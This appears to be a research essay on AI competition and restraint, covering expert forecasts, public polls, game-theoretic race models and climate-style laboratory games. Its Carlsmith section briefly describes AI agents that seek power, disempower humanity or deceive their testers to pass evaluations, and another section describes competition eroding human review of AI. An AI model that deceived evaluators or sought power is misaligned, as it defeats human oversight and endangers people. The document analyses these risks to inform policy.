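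The ninth wave also covered catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of humanity. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance that AI will cause one by 2100 at 10%, compared with 2% if progress is slow. Panelists broadly agreed that fast progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would ever reach this size, because they expected earlier, smaller ones to lead governments to impose protective rules. The skeptics in 2023 had much the same trust that people would respond to danger, and others disagreed with them then too.

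### More use in the meantime

The panel expects the use of AI to grow whether or not a government blocks a release. Its median expert predicted in 2025 that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The public's median forecast was 10%. The median expert also expected 15% of adults to use AI every day for companionship or emotional support by 2030, and 30% by 2040. These forecasts are compatible with even odds of a restriction, because people could keep using the old models if a government blocked a new one.

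In the tenth wave, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the average amount of money that surveyed American chatbot users would want in return for giving up AI for a month. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert and superforecaster predicted about $450 in 2026 and, if progress is rapid, $1,500 by 2030. Panelists noted that a minority of heavy users would pull the average up.

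If they are even roughly right, taking a system away from people will become harder each year, as one of the 2023 skeptics feared. A government can more easily defend blocking a model before release than shutting down one that people already rely on.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from the 2022 tournament with the answers to the 38 questions that had been resolved by 2025. The questions about AI included scores on three standard tests and the year an AI would first reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

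| What happened | Probability that experts gave it | Probability that superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts here, but this is only weak evidence against their low estimates of extinction risk. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on them held no consistent view about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The forecasters also expected much more progress in hydrogen fuel and carbon capture than there was, so they did not simply distrust new technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that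 always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. This is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that a government will do something for the first time.

More recent forecasts have had the same fault. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked predictions by several groups, including the panel, of which Todd is a member. Most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 on software tasks that take a person three hours, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which its AI agents had found.

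Predictions about use were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. They were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. But they underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Overall, this record gives some support to the 2023 skeptics' belief that adoption lags well behind ability, but it counts against forecasters who expected ability to grow slowly.

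The participants in Metaculus's 2023 workshop thought meaningful US policy on AI unlikely before 2027. They gave a 15% chance to limits on computing power by 2027, 15% to compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and 7% to rules by 2027 restricting AI systems' access to their own programming interfaces, a measure meant to stop the systems from improving themselves. They gave a 50% chance that three of the largest laboratories would jointly commit to limit development or deployment before 2027. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

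With less than a month of 2026 left, the US has no federal limit on the computing power used for training, as the workshop expected. Its forecast about reporting was less accurate, because in October 2023, a few months after the workshop, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The general prediction is harder to judge, because the workshop counted a policy as "meaningful" if it reduced existential risk by more than a trivial amount, which nobody can observe.

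It is also unclear whether the panel's 50% would rise or fall if its members corrected for underestimating AI progress. Faster progress would bring dangerous abilities sooner, giving governments more reason to act but less time to pass laws. Four of the Swift forecasters put the chance that the US government would impose a delay of at least a month at 25–30%, and four put it at 55–70%. Those in the lower group tended to expect very capable AI soonest.

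### What the public and AI researchers want

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. About half thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. The China result bears on Trump's argument against slowing AI, which is that China would gain an advantage.

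Other polls from the same month had broadly similar results. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports that half of voters in one survey said AI was moving too fast. This figure may be lower because the survey asked voters instead of all adults, or because the question was worded differently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs.

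People who agree that AI is moving too fast may want very different rules. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. A rule requiring a driver in the cab would address that fear, but a safety test before the release of a frontier model would not. It is also not obvious how elections would turn these worries into law. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought that either party would handle it better than the other.

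Fear of a great disaster is probably not the main reason the public wants a slower pace. Members of the public on the institute's panel thought a major harm event much less likely than the experts did. In the eighth wave, 42% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. In that wave, two-thirds of both the public and the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

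*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked AI researchers a similar question and found them more evenly divided. The question was what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Of the 675 who replied, about 35% wanted slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Only 5% chose "much slower". AI has changed a great deal in the three years since the survey.

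That question is especially useful because it includes the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Researchers can therefore answer "slower" without worrying about falling behind a rival company or country, and their answers reflect what they think would be best if everyone slowed together. Without that instruction, some who favour a general slowdown might oppose one that bound only their own country. The polls that use the phrase "too fast" leave respondents to make their own assumption about whether a slowdown would apply to everyone.

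Small changes in the wording of questions about AI can change the answers enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes an example from 2023. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Polls on regulation are unlikely to be off by nearly this much, because people have more practice at saying whether something is going too fast than at estimating tiny probabilities. But a single percentage from one poll, with one set of answer options, is weak evidence of how many people would support a particular law.

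### Wanting a rule while using the product

AI assisted nearly 6% of US work at the end of 2025, and in autumn 2026 most Americans said that it was developing too fast. These figures come from different surveys, so they do not show how many people both use AI and want it to slow down. A person can sincerely do both if they face a collective action problem.

Suppose a translator would need $450 a month to give up AI, because without it she would lose work to translators who use it. She also believes a general slowdown would be worth $600 a month to her in job security and peace of mind. If she gives up AI alone, she loses $450 and the industry carries on as before. If a law makes everyone give it up, she loses at most $450 and gains $600. It is therefore sensible for her to use AI every day and vote for the law. Most proposed restrictions would cost her even less, since they would delay new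 models and let her keep the one she has.

Leaders of AI companies are in a similar position. Ortutay and Sanders note that some of them have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while their companies keep developing frontier models. Their continued development does not settle whether they would accept or resist a rule that bound everyone. An executive risks little by calling for a slowdown while no law is in prospect, and a poll respondent gives up nothing by saying that AI is moving too fast. The translator's support for the law depended on valuing a slowdown at more than $450 a month, but pollsters did not ask people what they would give up to get one.

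## Models of competition and the incentive to deploy

Company leaders who call for a slowdown while building frontier AI may be in the same position as the translator, and formal models of competition help show when they are. Rivalry is only part of the reason to expect wide deployment, because a company with no competitors would still want to use a system that did valuable work.

### Usefulness without rivals

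*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI agents that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering or hacking; that make and carry out plans; and that understand the world well enough to see what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, gave an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build and deploy such agents if they became possible and affordable by 2070.

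The main incentive to deploy more capable AI was its usefulness. Running a business, designing an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions by predicting their effects, and an AI that can't do this can do only part of the job. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keeping them in a laboratory. In his example, if the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or make someone a billion dollars, somebody would let them, even knowing that they might one day seize power.

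People might also have an incentive to build planning agents even if they don't particularly want them. Training one general planner may be the cheapest way to automate many different jobs, including jobs that need no planning. Carlsmith compares this to a country where the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, so people who only want tables still buy flammable ones. Planning might also emerge in any sufficiently sophisticated system without anyone intending it.

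The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that planning agents will be unnecessary because collections of narrow systems will do the work instead. Little of it concerns restraint. Carlsmith noted that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task. This doubt looks weaker now. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, mentions AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. It also estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Some skeptics in the 2023 study thought powerful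 AI might be too expensive to deploy widely, but if costs fall this fast, they would only delay deployment.

Carlsmith's 80% is one of six probabilities, one for each step in an argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Capable planning agents become possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
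| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 5.1%. Someone who halved the second probability to 40% and kept the others would get 2.6%. To reach the skeptics' median of 0.12% by changing this step alone, they would have to put it below 2%. (The skeptics were forecasting for 2100, so the comparison is rough.)

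The steps are also less separate than multiplying their probabilities implies. Carlsmith gave a shorter version that leaves out incentives, lowers the third probability from 40% to 35%, and still gives about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%.

Carlsmith's 80% is the probability that people will have a strong incentive to deploy dangerous agents, not that they will deploy them. People can have that incentive and still decline, and Carlsmith counted that possibility mostly in the fourth step. The 35% doubt there includes the chance that society responds well to warning shots, and that companies and governments try hard to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. A forecaster who expects people to hold back should therefore mainly lower the probability of the fourth step.

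### A game between two labs

Suppose Alder has a rival, Rowan, with a model as good as Larch. Each must decide whether to release its model or hold it, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold, each earns 6 from its older products. If only one releases, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If both release, each earns 4. Every release also costs both labs 1 in expected harm, for instance because an accident with one lab's AI could make customers distrust the whole industry. The table gives Alder's result first.

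| | Rowan holds | Rowan releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds | 6, 6 | −1, 9 |
| Alder releases | 9, −1 | 2, 2 |

If Rowan holds, Alder gets 9 by releasing and 6 by holding. If Rowan releases, Alder gets 2 by releasing and loses 1 by holding. Alder therefore does better to release whatever Rowan does, and the same is true for Rowan. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and get 2, although each would get 6 if both held.

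A promise to hold would not help, because each lab would gain by breaking it. A penalty would. If a government charged 4 for each release, a lab that released alone would get 5 instead of 9, and each would lose 2 if both released. Alder would then do better to hold whatever Rowan did. Any penalty above 3 has this effect, and if both labs believe in it, nobody ever pays it. (A later section covers fines and liability in actual law.)

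Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has argued that an AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Changing one number in the game shows how. Suppose the sole releaser's market is worth only 6.5, perhaps because customers are slow to switch. A lab that releases alone then gets 5.5, less than the 6 it gets if both hold. Alder should therefore do whatever it expects Rowan to do, so both labs holding and both labs releasing are stable outcomes. The labs can reach the better outcome, in which both hold, without any penalty for releasing, as long as they trust each other enough or have some way to check on each other.

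They may need a lot of trust. If Alder thinks Rowan will hold with probability p, holding brings Alder 7p − 1 on average and releasing brings 3.5p + 2. Holding is better only if p is above about 86%. A lab that is 80% sure its rival will hold should still release, because holding alone would leave it much worse off.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same division in a model of two firms that choose when to permanently stop developing a technology. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

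The two economists begin with remarks made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said that a joint slowdown would be better, but doubted that anyone could enforce one. Amodei's preference fits both versions of the game, since in each the labs would rather both hold than both deploy. Hassabis's answer fits the second version better, because there a lab that knows its rivals will hold would not want to cheat.

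In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe conditions that make cooperation easier. One is trust, and the others correspond to the four results in the table. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more when all of them hold back (the 6), gain less by releasing while others hold (the 9), lose less by holding while a rival releases (the −1), and do worse when everyone releases (the 2). A government or an industry group can therefore make cooperation more likely without punishing anyone. For example, it could promise a contract to any lab that holds while its rival releases. If the contract were worth more than 3, a lab whose rival released would do better by holding than by releasing too.

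### A race to finish first

Labs also decide how carefully to build an AI system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

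A team gains more by taking risks when the maximum µ is small, because a less able team can then easily overtake a better one by cutting safety. When µ is large, the teams' abilities usually differ by more than any of them could make up this way.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. In return, it runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

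s = µ ÷ (e × n)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. More enmity and more teams therefore both make the race more dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a similar tendency among people playing a laboratory game. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins. It chooses s = lead ÷ e, again up to 1, where the lead is its margin over the second team. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay ahead.

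The table gives the overall chance of disaster for some sample values, calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about their positions. A team without this information takes moderate care. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But more information doesn't always raise the danger. The last row shows that when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a great deal, it is safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves.

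In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI developers were close to the first case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers now compare their models on public tests, so the last column is probably a better guide. The model's other assumptions still limit what it can show about real companies. It has a single finish line and a single winner, and each team sets its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do.

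Later economists have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines what happens when a government makes computing power cheaper for competing developers. This can increase or reduce safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more computing power.

### When rivals can respond

Firms can often see what their rivals are doing and change course. In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety, meaning alignment research and society's preparations, improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time.

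The firms might race at top speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on how much a firm's profits grow with its own capability (α), how much they shrink with its rival's (β), and how fast safety improves compared with the firms' top speed (g). In the simplest version, in which the yearly risk is the same however far the firms go beyond the safe level, there are two cutoffs:

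- Below a risk of (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race, and pacing cannot last.
- Above a risk of (1 − g) × α, pacing is stable and endless racing is not.

Between the cutoffs either outcome is possible, as in the version of the two-lab game with a market of 6.5. Suppose a year at top speed raises a firm's own profits by about 10% and cuts its rival's by about 5%, and that safety improves at half the top speed. The cutoffs are then yearly risks of 2.5% and 5%. If AI affected profits twice as strongly, both cutoffs would double, because firms accept more danger when being ahead is more profitable. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs, because firms that pace then give up less growth.

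These firms care only about their own profits, but they can still restrain themselves if the danger to those profits is large enough. But if AI is already far beyond the safe level, the leading firm keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Restraint is harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay before deployment is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before its rival finds out. Internal deployment creates this kind of delay.

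Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information, but the teams in their model cannot respond to one another, so a team that learns the race is close can only hurry. When firms can respond, each may hold back because it knows the other would notice if it didn't. A public test showing that two labs are level might therefore speed up a race, while reliable evidence that a rival has stopped training might slow it down.

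In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, better monitoring can backfire. A firm that will quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, because it loses little by waiting. If the firms have only moderate trust in each other, better monitoring can at first make an early stop less likely, and only very fast monitoring makes an early stop stable again. If they have little trust, both race until disaster strikes.

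Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three labs to estimate how much of a race comes from competition for customers and how much from ignoring harm to others. The modelled period starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from one to the other, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

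Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition to make the labs choose that speed. These numbers are therefore not evidence that labs will race. The breakdown of causes is more informative, though it depends on the same assumptions. The contest for customers accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead.

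The first version of the two-lab game works similarly. If Alder had to compensate Rowan for the harm from Larch's release, Alder would still get 8 from releasing alone, against 6 from holding. Making labs pay for the damage they do to one another would leave them with most of their reason to race. A single lab's restraint doesn't solve the problem either, because in Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace.

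### How competition could remove the cautious

Human oversight could also disappear without anyone deciding to abandon it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compared the process to evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio and colleagues, makes the same argument briefly, warning that competition may force organisations to cut back on human checks. It adds that AI systems would not need to scheme for influence if people freely gave it to them.

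Suppose two banks start at the same size. One has engineers approve every change that Larch makes, and grows by 5% a year. The other lets Larch work alone, which saves the engineers' time, and grows by 15% a year. After ten years the second bank has 71% of their combined business, and after twenty it has 86%. Most of the business then runs without human review, even though neither bank has changed its policy.

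When AI speeds up a job, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. If a person needs 100 hours to do a job and a colleague needs five more to check it, checking takes up about 5% of the total. If an AI does the same job in one hour and the check still takes five, checking takes up 83%. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still need humans to become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

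*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) offers automated share trading as a precedent. Faster trading gave firms an advantage, so automation spread widely before exchanges had adequate "circuit breakers" to halt trading in an emergency, and this contributed to sudden crashes. Exchanges later adopted circuit breakers, which shows that an industry can add safeguards after it has automated, at least when the early failures are survivable.

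The selection argument depends on carelessness being profitable. If Larch's unsupervised mistakes bankrupted more than about 9% of careless banks each year, the careful ones would gain business instead. Frequent, visible failures would therefore protect human review. Rare failures wouldn't, because if Larch caused one enormous failure after twenty years, most of the careful banks' business would already have gone to their rivals. A rule requiring every bank to check Larch's work would also remove the careless banks' advantage, unless customers could easily move to banks in countries without the rule.

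Selection is also weaker among organisations that rarely fail or face replacement. A court or a tax office can keep slow human review for decades without losing its work to a faster competitor. Armies do face rivals, but major powers rarely fight each other, so generals are more likely to automate because they fear losing than because armies that held back have already lost.

### The seller's own losses

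The most practical objection to these arguments, which Carlsmith takes seriously, is that dangerous products are bad for business. If engineers couldn't build planes that stayed in the air, people wouldn't fly, so they wouldn't keep dying in crashes. If cleaning robots sometimes killed cats, few people would buy them. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and customers cancelled orders worth tens of billions more.

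In the first version of the two-lab game, both labs would hold back without any government penalty if the expected harm to a lab from its own release were more than 4, instead of 1. Their choice therefore depends on how much of the damage would fall on the lab that sells the system. The Boeing case suggests that a seller can suffer huge losses, but also that the risk of such losses may not prevent a release, since the company had still put the plane into service.

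Drug companies compete fiercely to be first, yet they don't generally abandon safety. Carlsmith suggests that regulation, liability and customers' demands may have set a high enough minimum safety standard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* agrees but argues that AI largely lacks all three, because few AI products need official approval, liability law is undeveloped and customers find it hard to judge safety. These are weaknesses in present institutions. Bengio and colleagues propose making developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, including foreseeable harm from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

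Carlsmith replies that sellers can avoid only the dangers they can see. No company will knowingly sell an agent that is already useless or disobedient. The agents to worry about do well in every test, either because the tests miss the situations in which they would seek power or because the agents are deceiving their testers. Their good performance makes them more tempting to deploy. A company worth $500 billion also stands to lose at most $500 billion, even if its product does a hundred times that much damage, so its own losses give it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

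### What would have to be measured

A formal model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't establish that the assumed numbers are right. In the two-lab game, the labs need a penalty to hold back if a sole releaser's market is worth 10, but only trust if it is worth 6.5. Each lab weighs the harm it expects to suffer from its own release against the earnings it would add by releasing alone, and against the losses it would avoid by matching a rival's release. The harm from the rival's release doesn't affect the decision, because the lab suffers it either way.

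| | Matching a rival's release saves more than the harm | Matching a rival's release saves less than the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing alone adds more than the harm | Both release | One releases and the other holds |
| Releasing alone adds less than the harm | Both hold or both release, depending on trust | Both hold |

Researchers could estimate the two gains from business data, such as how many customers a lab wins with a new model and how many it loses when only its rival has one. Being first is worth less if competitors catch up within months, and more if customers stay for years afterward. Insurance premiums, legal settlements and sales lost after past accidents would give some idea of the harm to the seller.

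It would also help to know how much time a lab gains by cutting safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or accept a moratorium, where the benefit of racing depends on how uncertain the technology is. If the countries are evenly matched and only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 54% when uncertainty is high (σ = 1 in the paper's formula) and to about 82% when it is low (σ = 0.1). A country therefore has much less reason to take the risk of racing when uncertainty is high.

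Business data would not show whether society should want the labs to hold back their models. The two-lab game leaves out customers, who might benefit greatly from the models, and members of the public, who might be harmed by them. Two companies that agree to keep a good product off the market may be preventing a disaster or merely protecting their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics of a slowdown fear government intervention would mostly protect the companies already in the lead.

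The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to measure, and which game the labs are playing can depend on it. Suppose that Alder is worth 30 in the game's units and that releasing Larch might destroy the company. If Alder puts the chance of that at 20%, the expected loss is 6, and it should hold Larch back, whatever Rowan does. If it puts the chance at 0.12%, the expected loss is less than 0.04 and hardly affects the decision. The two percentages are the two groups' medians from the 2023 study and serve only as an illustration, but equally well-informed executives might disagree as widely.

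Carlsmith argues that as more developers become able to build dangerous agents, it becomes more likely that at least one will be overconfident or unusually willing to take risks. If each of ten developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

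## Laboratory games and policy simulations

Formal models assume that each company works out its best move and makes it. Researchers have also tested how real people behave, by having volunteers play games for money under a shared danger and by asking officials and experts to act out AI crises. Participants sometimes hold back. Groups do best when the danger is large and everyone knows exactly how much restraint will prevent it, but AI developers do not know how much restraint would be enough.

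### Paying to prevent a shared loss

*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers divided 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into the group's fund, which would pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the group.

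Each student's fair share was €20. The table shows what a student could expect to take home if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk were right not to pay if they cared only about money, and those facing 50% had nothing to gain on average by paying. Only the groups facing 90% had a strong shared interest in reaching the target, and half of them still missed it. Most of the groups that missed it fell only a little short, so their members gave up nearly half their money and then probably lost the rest.

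A developer who thinks the risk from AI is tiny is in a similar position to the 10% groups. But the 90% groups show that even people who all agree that the risk is very high may fail to act together.

Parties to real negotiations also have unequal resources. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version but gave members of some groups different starting sums, from €20 to €60. Poorer players tended to give a larger share of their money than richer ones.

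*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups in a later climate game did better when players could tell one another how they felt and how they expected things to go, even if the players came from different cultures. Communication made cooperative players more willing to keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behavior of determined free riders.

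Free riders may be a bigger problem in AI than in the climate games, where a generous player can make up for a selfish one by paying more. If one company releases a model that can cause a catastrophe, its competitors cannot undo that by being more careful with their own.

### A danger line nobody can see

The students in Milinski's experiment knew that €120 would be enough. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared groups that knew the target with groups that knew only its range. They also varied whether players knew how much they would lose if they missed it. Cooperation collapsed when the target was uncertain, but uncertainty about the loss made little difference. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) describes the same pattern across several later experiments.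 Groups that know the threshold can usually avoid crossing it, but "catastrophe is all but guaranteed" for groups that don't.

A simplified game shows why. Suppose ten people must pay €100 between them to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them €15, and nine have paid €10 each. The tenth should pay €10 to avoid losing €15. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but still averages €15, the tenth should still pay.

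Now suppose that a disaster would cost each person exactly €15, but the sum needed to prevent it is equally likely to be anything from €75 to €125. Once the group has paid €75, each further euro lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points, which is worth 30 cents to the person who pays and €3 to the whole group. Each person therefore does better to keep the euro, and the group suffers a disaster that would have cost less to prevent.

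AI developers face a similar problem. Nobody knows how capable a model must be, or how much authority people must give it, before a catastrophe becomes likely. Alder can reason that the next version of Larch is only slightly more capable than the last and is probably still safe. Alder would receive all the revenue from releasing it, while everyone would share the small added danger. If Alder knew that a particular step would cause a disaster, it would have a strong self-interested reason to avoid that step.

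Better measurement could change this. In the simplified game, if the players learn that the sum needed is between €95 and €105, each euro within that range lowers the risk by ten percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the player who pays it, so it makes sense to pay. Research that narrowed down where AI becomes dangerous could therefore encourage restraint even if it showed the danger to be no greater than people had thought. A vague warning that AI might be dangerous at some point would do less, but it would probably still have some effect, since groups in the climate experiments cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

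Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that a threshold existed. AI developers are worse off in this respect, because AI researchers disagree even about whether there is one. But there are only a few frontier developers and they can watch one another for years, which may make cooperation easier for them than for ten strangers in a laboratory.

### A race for two pounds

In the climate games, restraint costs money but doesn't let a rival get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han built their experiment around a race, in which each participant played one of two companies competing for "technological supremacy". They recruited people online, mostly in their twenties and thirties, and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

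In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more in that round. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

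Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

The table uses the experiment's rules to calculate the average earnings, in units, of players who make the same choice every time. The last row shows what people did from the second round on.

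| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe choices actually made | 64% | 56% | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, someone who had to make the same choice every time would do best to make the same choice as the rival, as in the version of the two-lab game where trust is enough for both to hold back. Yet people made unsafe choices more than half the time, even when a pair that always did so would earn almost 90% less than a safe pair.

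Part of the explanation is that a little cheating could bring a large gain. In a nine-round race, a player who chose unsafe once against a rival who was always safe would win by half a step. The player's prize would double from 50 units to 100, and the risk of a setback would be only 10% even in the most dangerous version. Giving the whole prize to whoever is slightly ahead therefore encourages small departures from safety, and the rival may respond to them. Real AI companies can usually earn money from second place, which weakens this incentive.

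Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but people were no more careful at 90%. The researchers later added the 10% version, in which people took somewhat more risks. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they raced.

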